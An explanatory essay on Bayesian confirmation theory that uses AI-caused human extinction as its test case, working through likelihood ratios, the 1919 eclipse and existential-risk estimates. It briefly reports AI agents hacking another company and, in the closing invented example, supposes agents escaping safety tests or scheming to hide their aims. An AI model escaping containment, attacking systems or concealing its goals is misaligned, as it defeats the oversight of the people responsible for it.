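# Judging how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis when its likelihood cannot be computed, with AI extinction as the test case

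## What it means for evidence to support a hypothesis

Confirmation theory is the branch of the philosophy of science concerned with when and how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Its most influential version today is Bayesian, named after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem it uses. On this view, evidence supports a hypothesis over a rival to the degree that the hypothesis makes the evidence more probable than the rival does. Doctors reason this way when they interpret diagnostic tests, and British codebreakers used the same reasoning in the Second World War.

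To use that answer, one needs a probability for the evidence under each hypothesis, which is far easier to get for some hypotheses than for others. Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads, tosses it ten times and sees eight heads. Anyone who knows a little probability theory can calculate how strongly this result supports a specific bias over fairness, and people who disagree about other things will get the same number.

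Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls extinction the most likely outcome in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, and by that he means the death of every human. The research group AI Impacts asked published AI researchers for the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, also finds 10% not unreasonable, but says in the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI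 Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

There are plenty of numbers, but none of them serves the same purpose as the coin calculation. Going through that calculation slowly helps show why.

### Likelihoods and odds

In this section, h is the hypothesis, r is its rival and e is the evidence. The *likelihood* of h is P(e given h), the probability of the evidence if h is true. The term is easy to misread, because in ordinary English a "likely" hypothesis is a probable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the terminology unfortunate but by now unavoidable.

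The probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, P(h given e), can be very different from the likelihood, P(e given h). The encyclopedia's example is J. Doe, a randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000. Let h be that Doe died during that year, and e that Doe was 75 or older. About 2.4 million Americans died that year, and 1.36 million of them were that old, so P(e given h) is 0.57. But 16.6 million Americans were that old, so P(h given e) is 1.36 million divided by 16.6 million, or 0.082.

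Bayes' theorem connects the two. By definition P(h given e) is P(h and e) divided by P(e), and P(h and e) equals P(e given h) times P(h). Write the same thing for r, divide one equation by the other, and P(e) cancels:

P(h given e) / P(r given e) = [P(e given h) / P(e given r)] × [P(h) / P(r)]

The last fraction is the *prior odds*, which is how much more probable h is than r before considering the evidence. The fraction on the left is the *posterior odds*, the same comparison after considering it. The middle fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, also called the Bayes factor. The evidence favours h if this ratio is above 1, r if it is below 1, and neither if it is exactly 1.

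Removing P(e) helps a lot because it is an average over every hypothesis that might be true, which is hard to work out for anyone who has not thought of them all. Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, prefers the ratio form for this reason, and stresses that the likelihood ratio includes everything the evidence contributes. Any other considerations go into the prior odds.

### Eight heads in ten tosses

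Let h be that the coin lands heads with probability 0.8 on every toss, and r that it is fair. Each of these is a *simple hypothesis*: by itself it fixes a probability for every possible outcome. ("The coin is biased", with no figure attached, is not simple, and that causes trouble later.)

Eight heads and two tails can come in 45 different orders. If h is true, each order has probability 0.8^8 × 0.2^2, so

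P(e given h) = 45 × 0.8^8 × 0.2^2 ≈ 0.302

If the coin is fair, every sequence of ten tosses has probability 1/1024, so

P(e given r) = 45/1024 ≈ 0.044

The likelihood ratio is about 6.9. The 45 cancels, so the ratio is the same whether the evidence is the total number of heads or the exact sequence. Eight heads was fairly improbable even for the biased coin, with a probability of 0.302, and it favours that hypothesis only because it was much more improbable for the fair coin.

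Two people see this result. The first drew the coin blindly from a box that held one biased coin and one fair one. Her prior odds are 1 to 1, so her posterior odds are 6.9 to 1. Since there are only two possibilities, she should give the biased coin a probability of 6.9/7.9, or 87%. The second found the coin in his change and thinks prior odds of about 1 to 1,000 are right for a coin like that. His posterior odds are 6.9 to 1,000, a probability of roughly 0.7%.

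They saw the same tosses and agree on both likelihoods, so the evidence multiplied each person's odds by the same factor. They disagree afterwards only because they started with different odds.

### Support and belief

The evidence supports the biased coin by nearly seven to one, yet the man with the change is still almost certain that the coin is fair. These are consistent because *support* is the change that evidence makes to the standing of a hypothesis, while how probable the hypothesis ends up also depends on where it started. Likewise, learning that J. Doe was 75 or older favours death over survival by a ratio of about 10, but raises the probability of death only from 0.9% to 8.2%. In a courtroom example from *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism*, a paper on the foundations of statistics, a bloody glove favours the suspect's guilt, but a juror who also knows of a trustworthy alibi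 is not justified in believing that the suspect is guilty.

A large enough likelihood ratio can also outweigh a tiny prior. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper published decades after his death, Turing (2015) imagines three intercepted messages, each with V as its 17th letter and G as its 18th. He guesses a prior probability of 1 in 5,000,000 that this is a rule of the cipher. If the rule holds, all three messages are certain to show VG. If the letters are random, a given message shows it with probability 1/676, and all three do with probability 1/676^3, about one in 309 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 309 million, and the posterior odds are roughly 60 to 1 in favour of the rule.

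He then calls the argument "to some extent fallacious" because it allows only two possibilities. It leaves out others. VG might appear in that place only on that day, or it might stand for a common pair such as TH. A likelihood ratio compares only the two hypotheses it is given, and both can be bad. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* illustrates this with a piece of white metal, found near a tin mine, that burns bluish-white. The colour favours cerium, which burns blue, over cadmium, which burns red, but the metal is most probably tin.

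Even a likelihood of 1, the highest possible, is not enough to justify believing a hypothesis. Suppose that someone looks at the ten tosses and proposes that a hidden mechanism forced exactly eight heads. The evidence is certain under that hypothesis, so its likelihood is 3.3 times that of the 0.8 coin and nearly 23 times that of the fair coin. Hardly anyone would accept it, however, because hardly anyone would have given it more than a negligible prior probability.

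### The law of likelihood

Bayes' theorem is undisputed mathematics, but it does not settle what "support" should mean. The law of likelihood is a proposal for how to define it. The philosopher Ian Hacking put the law forward under that name in 1965, and A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall later defended it.

Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*, distinguish a weak and a strong form of the law of likelihood. Under the weak law, e favours h over r if and only if P(e given h) is greater than P(e given r). Under the strong law, the ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, also measures *how much* e favours h. In one of their examples, one outcome has probability 0.423 under the first hypothesis and 0.039 under the second, and another outcome has 0.564 and 0.052. The weak law implies only that both outcomes favour the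 first hypothesis. The strong law also implies that they favour it equally, since the ratio is 10.8 in both cases, and that an outcome with probabilities 0.12 and 0.01, a ratio of 12, would favour it slightly more.

The law goes beyond the theorem by letting a scientist report "6.9 in favour of the biased coin" as a finding about the evidence and leave the prior odds to the reader. Royall wanted this because priors are generally unknown or personal. Bayesians also have a reason to report the ratio separately, because the odds form holds for any prior. As Mayo-Wilson and Saraf point out, the likelihood ratio is therefore the factor by which every Bayesian's odds shift on learning e, provided they all accept the same likelihoods.

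The strong law has competitors. In *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence*, Eells and Fitelson (2000) list several measures of support and call the difference between P(h given e) and P(h) the most standard. That difference is 0.37 for the woman with the box and 0.006 for the man with the change. The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem*, a student passes an exam, which supports two hypotheses about the courses she took. The first hypothesis gains more if support is measured by how far the evidence multiplies the probability (1.88 against 1.42), but the second gains more if it is measured by how far the evidence multiplies the odds (106.2 against 2.16). Both hypotheses gain on either measure. The likelihood ratio seems the best choice for an argument between people whose priors differ, because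 it is the quantity they can share, but that is a reason of convenience, and the weak law is better justified.

Another objection, from frequentist statisticians, is that the law of likelihood takes no account of how often so large a ratio would turn up if the coin were fair. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood) (2014)*, a post on the Error Statistics blog, traces this question to Egon Pearson and Jerzy Neyman in 1930. A fair coin gives eight or more heads in ten tosses 5.5% of the time, but under the law of likelihood that figure is irrelevant because it depends on results that did not occur.

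How much the objection matters depends on when someone chose the hypotheses. If they chose both before the tosses, the chance of a ratio of k or more in favour of the false one is at most 1/k, so large misleading ratios are rare. This limit doesn't hold if someone invents h afterwards. Whatever number of heads comes up, they can propose a mechanism that forced exactly that number, and this hypothesis will beat the fair coin by a factor of at least four, even when the coin is fair. A defender of the law can correctly reply that this is support, not belief, but a reader given only the ratio still needs to know whether the hypothesis came before the evidence.

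### Adding up evidence

Evidence usually arrives in pieces. The posterior odds after one piece serve as the prior odds for the next, so the likelihood ratios multiply. Turing works through a man who has died, possibly of heart failure, with figures that he cheerfully describes as no doubt hopelessly inaccurate. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Three facts about the man are available:

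| Evidence | Probability given heart failure | Probability given another cause | Likelihood ratio | Decibels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in his bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10 |
| All three | 2/15 | 1/480 | 64 | 18.1 |

The posterior odds are 64 × 1/4, or 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

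The last column holds ten times the base-10 logarithm of each ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes it easier to combine thousands of ratios, as a codebreaker may have to. Turing called the unit a deciban, after the town of Banbury, and it is also called a decibel of evidence. Ten decibels multiply the odds by 10, and three roughly double them. Each head adds 2.0 decibels in favour of the 0.8 bias and each tail subtracts 4.0, so eight heads and two tails add 8.4. The man with the change started at −30 decibels, so he would need four such batches of ten tosses before he should think the coin is more likely biased than fair.

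This adding and multiplying assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, one piece of evidence doesn't change the probability of another. If we already know that the man died of heart failure, learning that he slept on the ground floor must not change the probability that he died in bed. The same must hold if we know that he died of something else.

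The tosses are independent only conditional on the coin's bias. The woman with the box doesn't know the bias, so for her they are not independent. Before the first toss she should expect heads with probability 65%, and after one head with probability 68%, because the head is evidence that the coin is biased.

When the assumption fails, multiplying the ratios exaggerates the strength of the evidence. Suppose two honest and careful witnesses watch the same ten tosses and each reports eight heads. Multiplying 6.9 by 6.9 gives 47, but the correct total is still 6.9, because after the first report the second is practically certain under either hypothesis, so its ratio is 1. Likewise, five newspapers that carry Hubinger's estimate are much closer to one piece of evidence than to five. In general, the second ratio is P(e2 given h and e1) divided by P(e2 given r and e1), where e1 and e2 are the first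 and second pieces of evidence.

### What the calculation needed

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the extinction claim in the Scripps News report because, she says, scientific claims must be falsifiable. Strictly speaking, the coin hypotheses aren't falsifiable either, since any run of tosses is possible with both a fair coin and one with a bias of 0.8. They are still testable in a weaker sense, which is enough, because each gives every result a definite probability and the probabilities differ.

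The ratio of 6.9, the two posteriors and the decibels above all required P(e given h) and P(e given r), and no prior could have replaced them. The published figures about AI, Hubinger's 10% and the survey's median, are probabilities of the hypothesis, and a likelihood ratio can't be derived from them. The closest substitute is the change in the survey's median over time. Portfolio gives it as 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, which roughly doubles the odds. But that change measures how far the median moved in a changing group of respondents, and doesn't show whether any evidence justified the move.

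In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company, and the Los Angeles Times connects the attack with long-standing fears about AI. To apply the odds form to this episode, someone would have to state how probable such an attack was if AI will cause human extinction, and how probable it was if AI will not.

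## How a scientific model supplies the likelihood

The two simple hypotheses about the coin, that it has a bias of 0.8 and that it is fair, imply likelihoods by definition. Few hypotheses outside statistics textbooks do. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* distinguishes such *statistical hypotheses* from *scientific hypotheses*, such as "the coin is evenly weighted", which describes the coin but not how it behaves when tossed. If a machine tosses an evenly weighted coin so that it always lands heads, ten heads in ten tosses have probability 1 rather than 1/1024. For the hypothesis to imply anything about the evidence, we must add a further claim, called an *auxiliary assumption*, such as "nobody has rigged the tosses".

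The paper's other example is a psychologist who tests whether a supposed psychic predicts coin tosses better than chance. Suppose he gets 70 out of 100 right. Guessing gives exactly that score about twice in 100,000 attempts, which casts serious doubt on the statistical hypothesis that he is guessing. But the psychologist wanted to know whether precognition exists, and she can still deny that it does, because he may have seen the coins.

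According to the paper, when a hypothesis is scientific, the usual distinction between objective likelihoods and subjective priors is often only one of degree. A likelihood is also a degree of belief, but one that most scientists in a field share because they accept the same theory and know the same instruments. That seems right, and it means that a likelihood can be as personal as a prior in a field with no shared theory.

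### Starlight in 1919

A famous test of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity from 1915, shows how many steps lie between a theory and a likelihood. The theory implies that starlight bends as it passes the Sun, which makes stars near the Sun's edge appear slightly out of place. Will (2014), in *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*, explains that Newton's law, applied to a particle moving at the speed of light, gives a deflection of 0.875 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.) In general relativity the curvature of space adds the same amount again. Physicists now write this as

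deflection = ½ × (1 + γ) × 1.75 arcseconds

where γ measures how much mass curves space. The Newtonian value corresponds to γ = 0. General relativity sets γ to exactly 1, and Einstein had no freedom to adjust it. If he had claimed only that mass curves space to some extent, γ could have had many values, and so could the deflection.

In *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920) listed three alternatives, "apart from possible surprises": no deflection, 0.87 arcseconds and 1.75 arcseconds. To tell these apart, British astronomers photographed the stars around the Sun during the total eclipse of 29 May 1919, from Sobral in Brazil and from Principe, an island off West Africa. They compared the glass photographic plates with plates of the same stars taken at night, when the Sun was elsewhere in the sky.

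The shifts were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, and a small change in a telescope's magnification also moves the stars on the plate. So the analysis uses two equations for each star:

horizontal shift = ax + by + c + αE₁

vertical shift = dx + ey + f + αE₂

Here x and y are the star's position on the plate, and the constants a to f account for differences in magnification, rotation and centring between the two plates. E₁ and E₂ are the pattern of shifts that gravity should cause, which is strongest near the Sun, and α is the deflection at the Sun's edge. The best instrument, a 4-inch telescope at Sobral, recorded seven stars, giving 14 equations for the 7 unknowns (a to f and α). The solution was α = 1.98 arcseconds.

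That is not 1.75. If we combined general relativity with the assumption of a perfect telescope, this result would be impossible. To get a likelihood we also need to know how far readings tend to fall from the truth. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, convert the astronomers' own error estimate into a standard deviation of 0.18 arcseconds. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of a reading z standard deviations from the true value is proportional to exp(−z²/2):

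Einstein: z = (1.98 − 1.75)/0.18 = 1.28, so exp(−z²/2) ≈ 0.44

Newton: z = (1.98 − 0.87)/0.18 = 6.17, so exp(−z²/2) ≈ 0.0000000055

The likelihood ratio is about 80 million in favour of Einstein's prediction. Clouds at Principe left only two usable plates, which gave a deflection of 1.61 arcseconds with a standard deviation of 0.45. For those plates, the same calculation gives a ratio of only 3.7.

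The ratio of 80 million is not very reliable, because it is extremely sensitive to the error estimate. In *Cosmography, Decelerating Past, and Cosmological Models*, John uses a standard deviation of 0.16 and gets about 10 billion, but warns that the published error bars now seem far too small. If the standard deviation were 0.36, the ratio would drop to about 95. We can be much more confident about which theory the measurement favours. As long as errors are equally likely in either direction and small ones are more likely than large ones, 1.98 favours Einstein's theory, because it is closer to 1.75 than to 0.87.

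All of this assumes that nothing pushed the readings in one direction. Dyson and his colleagues considered whether gas around the Sun could have bent the light, and calculated that the gas would have to be impossibly dense. The second telescope at Sobral was a harder case. Its images were out of focus during the eclipse, probably because the Sun's heat had distorted the mirror that fed light into it. Its plates imply a deflection of 0.93 arcseconds if the heat also changed the magnification, and 1.52 if it didn't. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation is 0.48 either way. Then 0.93 favours Newton by 4.3 to 1, and 1.52 favours Einstein by 2.2 to 1, so which theory the plates favour depends on an auxiliary assumption about the telescope.

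The astronomers discarded these plates. In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that there was no decisive reason to do so and accused Eddington of bias towards Einstein. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reply that the two philosophers mistook the scatter among the plates, 0.48 arcseconds, for the whole uncertainty, which must also include the unknown error from the mirror. Even if we accept 0.48, the weighted average of all three telescopes is 1.82 arcseconds, which is 5.9 standard deviations from Newton's prediction. They call such averages indicative only, because the calculation assumes independent, normal errors. According to *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019), Dyson dropped the plates, and he didn't share Eddington's enthusiasm for the theory. Davidson, who had operated the telescope, had judged it untrustworthy before the analysis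 began. The charge of bias therefore looks weak. Will reports that a remeasurement of the same plates in 1979 gave 1.55 arcseconds.

Even a perfect measurement of the deflection of light would not have ruled out every rival to Einstein's theory. In 1922 the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead published a theory of gravity, designed to keep space-time flat, that predicts the same deflection as Einstein's. The likelihood ratio between the two theories is therefore 1, however good the telescope. Their predictions differ on whether gravity reddens light, and Will dates the first true measurement of that effect to 1960.

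### A missing formula and a missing model

The eclipse calculation was easy because the normal distribution has a simple formula. Often scientists have a model but no usable formula. An epidemiologist may have a good model of how influenza spreads through a town, in which each infected person meets a certain number of people a day and infects each of them with a certain probability. To calculate the probability of the case counts that doctors reported, she would have to add up the probabilities of every possible chain of who infected whom, and there are far too many chains. However, she can easily run the model on a computer and see what happens. Approximate Bayesian computation turns such runs into a likelihood:

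1. Draw a value for each unknown quantity, such as the infection rate, from the prior distribution that the hypothesis assigns to it.
2. Run the model with these values to produce an artificial outbreak.
3. Summarise the artificial outbreak and the real one in the same way, for example by the total number of cases and the week of the peak.
4. Keep the run if the two summaries differ by less than a chosen tolerance, and otherwise discard it.
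5. Repeat many times.

The fraction of runs she keeps estimates the probability, under the hypothesis, of getting data within the tolerance of the real data. She then does the same for the rival hypothesis and divides one fraction by the other. We can check this method on the coin from the previous section. Out of 100,000 simulated batches of ten tosses, a coin with a bias of 0.8 gives exactly eight heads in about 30,200 and a fair coin in about 4,400, so the ratio is again 6.9.

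The method has weaknesses. A crude summary can discard the detail that distinguishes two hypotheses, and an outcome with a probability of one in a billion will probably not occur in a million runs. But these are computational problems that faster computers or better algorithms reduce.

Neither helps someone who has no model to run. Anyone can write a program in which AI causes human extinction in 10% of runs, but the 10% is just a number the programmer typed in. The epidemiologist's infection rates, by contrast, come from other outbreaks, and other epidemiologists can check them. When people say that a likelihood "cannot be computed", it matters a lot whether they lack a formula or a model.

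### Asteroids, a burning atmosphere and particle colliders

Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can count how often it happens. For some possible causes, though, scientists have a model that connects the catastrophe to things they can observe.

Asteroids are the clearest case. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how to estimate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth. The theory is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity, and the model adds the observed positions, velocities and masses of the bodies involved. Each possible orbit implies where in the sky the asteroid should appear on a given night. Astronomers know how accurate their telescopes are, so they can calculate how likely each new sighting would be if the asteroid were on an orbit that hits the Earth, and how likely if it were on one that misses. They can therefore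 gather evidence about an impact long before it would happen.

Undiscovered asteroids need a different model, usually based on how often impacts happened in the past, and the results are less precise. Ord and his colleagues cite an annual probability of about one in a billion for a large impact, while Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, give one in 10 million for an impact that would cause extinction. A short record is weak evidence about the rate. If asteroids of some size hit with a probability of 0.004 a year, the probability of a century without an impact is 67%. If the annual probability is 0.001, it is 90%. A century without an impact therefore favours the lower rate by a ratio of only 1.35, which is why some researchers also count near misses.

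During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to fuse more nitrogen, the whole atmosphere could burn. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller addressed this worry in a Los Alamos report of 1946. They used a model to compare the energy fusion would release at each temperature with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, so the reaction would die out. They had no good measurements of the nitrogen reaction, so they assumed it happened very readily, which made the danger look larger.

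Particle colliders raised a similar worry. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States or the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Europe would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Others feared clumps of "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more strange matter, or a disturbance that would shift the vacuum of space into a lower energy state and destroy everything as it spread at the speed of light.

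The main reply is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's for billions of years. Ord and his colleagues describe how Giddings and Mangano used this in 2008 to argue that the LHC would not produce a dangerous black hole. They gave several theoretical reasons to expect any such black hole to evaporate at once. If it didn't evaporate, it could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which conflicts with current physics. If it did both survive and lose its charge, it would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or be of a kind that cosmic rays would also have produced inside white dwarfs and neutron stars. Black holes of the second kind would quickly destroy these very dense stars, but astronomers see white dwarfs and neutron stars far older than this would allow. In terms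 of likelihoods, such old stars are very improbable if fast-growing, stable black holes are possible at LHC energies, and unsurprising if they are not.

The Earth's own survival is much weaker evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. We would see an intact Earth even if most planets like it had been destroyed, so this observation is about equally probable on both hypotheses. The safety case for RHIC did not account for this, and the collider had been running for five years by then. After correcting for it, Tegmark and Bostrom still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

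### The chance that the argument is wrong

The flaw in the RHIC case illustrates a general problem. A safety report that gives a probability of catastrophe gives it on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Ord and his colleagues write the probability that we actually want as

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

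Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that the chance of a serious flaw in its argument is one in a thousand, and that if there is a flaw the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

This is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's own figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the report's figure smaller would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but that Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. With that number in the first term and the same guesses in the second, the total is still one in a million.

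Ord and his colleagues divide the flaws in scientific arguments into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the theory of his day did not include radioactivity. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 had a predicted yield of 4 to 8 megatons but produced 15, because the designers' model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Calculation errors include the roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses that hospital staff get wrong. As for how often papers are flawed, one statistical analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The strange-matter argument for RHIC, which put the risk below two in a billion a year, takes about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which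 is more than a million times the risk the argument was meant to establish.

Given these figures, one in a thousand is a reasonable, perhaps generous, guess for P(not A). P(X given not A) is the probability of catastrophe when the model has failed, so by definition no model supplies it, and Ord and his colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. A flaw also need not mean danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the RHIC argument, the new upper limit on the risk was lower than the old one. The formula is correct because it follows from the axioms of probability, but for a well-studied hazard nearly all of its output can come from a guess.

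The formula still shows what a safety claim commits people to. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC requires P(X), the probability of disaster, to be below about 0.00000015. If only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious flaw, then P(X given not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, must be below 0.15%. Ord and his colleagues say that anyone who claims this needs to argue for it. A second, independent argument also helps because both would have to fail, which is why the three-part case about black holes is strong.

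The correction matters mainly for very small probabilities. If an argument puts the risk at 10%, allowing for a flaw in it might move the estimate to 10.001%. For estimates like Hubinger's 10% for AI, it matters more whether the number comes from a model at all.

### What published probabilities rest on

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, looked at 67 published claims about the probability of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and related catastrophes, across 13 hazards. "Likelihood" in their title means the probability of the catastrophe. The last column gives their informal rating of how well each method uses the available evidence.

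| Method | Source of the number | Hazards | Rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasoning about humanity's place in history | Extinction in general | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Past frequencies or a simple formula | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space weather, particle physics, asteroids | Low |
| Fault trees | A diagram of failures that lead to disaster, with a probability for each | Nuclear war, AI | Medium |
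| Adapted large-scale models | Existing scientific models | Pandemics, climate, asteroids | High |
| Individual opinion | One person's judgment | Extinction in general, climate, asteroids, nuclear war | Low to medium |
| Opinion surveys | An average or median of many judgments | AI, nuclear war, extinction in general | Medium |
| Structured elicitation | Judgments by experts who follow a set procedure, often with discussion | Pandemics, nuclear war, extinction in general | Medium to high |
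| Prediction markets | Bets | Extinction in general | Medium |

Only the adapted models come close to the eclipse test, because scientists have already checked their theory and most of their auxiliary assumptions on ordinary outbreaks, weather or orbits. But even these models are being used outside the range they were built for. Climate models, for example, were not designed to assess catastrophes, so a catastrophic result could reflect either a real danger or a failure of the model.

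A model in a weaker sense doesn't produce a shared likelihood unless people also agree on its inputs. Two teams estimated the chance that research on more dangerous strains of influenza would cause a pandemic. They used the same toy model, which multiplies the probability that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the probability that it then escapes and spreads. Their answers differ by a factor of more than 10 million because they used different inputs. Similarly, Rowe and Beard quote an estimate of the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia that ranges from 0.001% to 7%. Such a model is still useful because people can use it to identify which number they disagree about.

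Of the 66 sources that Beard and his colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument, and these included every source on AI. Surveys were the main method for AI, but their medians don't combine like probabilities. Multiplying the median estimate that superintelligence will arrive by the median estimate that it would then cause extinction can give a substantially different result from the median when the same people estimate the chance of extinction from superintelligence directly. Researchers have also drawn fault trees for AI. A tree shows how the probabilities of separate failures combine, but someone still has to supply those probabilities, and for AI there are no observations comparable to the plates from Sobral or the old white dwarfs to check them against.

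## Why a broad hypothesis has no likelihood of its own

Eight heads in ten tosses favour a coin that lands heads 80% of the time over a fair one by 6.9 to 1. Now suppose someone claims only that the coin favours heads, without saying how strongly. The claim would also be true if the coin landed heads 99% of the time. Such a coin has only a 0.4% chance of giving exactly eight heads, because it rarely lands tails twice in ten tosses, while a fair coin has a 4.4% chance. The same tosses therefore favour a fair coin over the 99% coin by nearly 11 to 1. Whether they support "the coin favours heads" depends on how probable each possible bias is if the coin favours heads.

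A claim like this is a *composite hypothesis*, meaning it can be true in several ways, each of which gives the evidence a different probability. Each way is a *specific version* of the hypothesis. "AI will cause human extinction" is also composite, and has far more versions than the claim about the coin.

### The likelihood as an average

Suppose that the versions v₁, v₂ and so on exclude each other and cover every way in which h can be true. Then

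P(e given h) = P(e given v₁) × P(v₁ given h) + P(e given v₂) × P(v₂ given h) + …

This follows from the definition of conditional probability. If e and h are both true, exactly one version of h is true along with e, so P(e and h) is the sum of P(e and v₁), P(e and v₂) and so on. Dividing by P(h) gives the formula. The likelihood of a composite hypothesis is thus an average of its versions' likelihoods, each weighted by P(v given h), the probability of that version if h is true.

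Sometimes the weights are known. If nine out of ten of a shop's trick coins have a bias of 0.8 and the rest have a bias of 0.99, then "this is one of the shop's trick coins" gives eight heads in ten tosses a probability of 0.9 × 0.302 + 0.1 × 0.004, or 0.27. Anyone who knows the shop's stock will get the same number. When the weights are unknown, someone has to judge how plausible each version was before the tosses. Those judgements are prior probabilities, so the likelihood of a composite hypothesis then contains the subjectivity that people usually attribute to priors.

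Astronomers had this problem with Copernicus. If the Earth travels round the Sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, and even the best observers, such as Tycho Brahe, saw no shift. Copernicus could still be right if the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. If they were near, the observation had a probability of 0, and if they were extremely distant, it had a probability of 1. So

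P(no visible shift given Copernicus) = P(stars extremely distant given Copernicus)

Here the likelihood is one of the weights. Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, writes that before Newton there seemed to be no reasonable way to evaluate the likelihood, and that such huge distances looked like an excuse to save the theory. In Brahe's own system the Earth stands still, so the absence of a shift was certain. Salmon thinks Brahe's system was clearly the best theory available at the time. The stars later turned out to be extremely distant.

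### An invented escape

The numbers in this example are invented. Let e be the evidence that a new AI agent breaks out of a particular safety test, h the hypothesis that AI will cause human extinction, and r the hypothesis that it will not. Nina and Paul agree that extinction could happen in three ways. In "open defiance", agents routinely ignore their limits and nobody ever gets them under control. In "misuse", AI does as it is told and people use it to kill everyone. In "scheming", AI hides its aims until nobody can stop it. They also agree that humanity could survive in two ways. Either agents often ignore their limits but developers learn to contain them, or training makes agents reliably obedient.

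| Specific version | P(e given version) | Nina's weight | Paul's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: open defiance | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Extinction: misuse | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Extinction: scheming | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Survival: contained defiance | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Survival: obedience | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

For Nina,

P(e given h) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.47

P(e given r) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18

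and the likelihood ratio is about 2.6 in favour of extinction. For Paul,

P(e given h) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23

P(e given r) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42

and the ratio is about 0.55, so the escape favours survival. If both of them start with a 10% probability of extinction, Nina ends at 22% and Paul at 6%.

Neither Paul nor Nina has made a mistake. Paul thinks an AI able to kill everyone would probably be careful enough to behave in tests, and that if humanity survives, it will be after many visible failures. Nina thinks survival would probably require well-behaved agents from the start. They agree on all five specific likelihoods and on the prior probability of extinction, but unlike the two people who judged the coin, they disagree about which hypothesis the evidence supports.

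Salmon points out that priors "wash out" as evidence accumulates only if people agree about the likelihoods. Nina and Paul agree on the specific likelihoods, so their priors would eventually wash out. Each escape shifts their weights towards the versions that made it probable. If agents broke out of eight tests in a row, and the tests were independent once the version is fixed, the total evidence would favour extinction by about 15 to 1 for Nina and 1.1 to 1 for Paul. But tests of similar agents trained in similar ways are far from independent, and in a real case people would also dispute the 0.6 and the 0.5.

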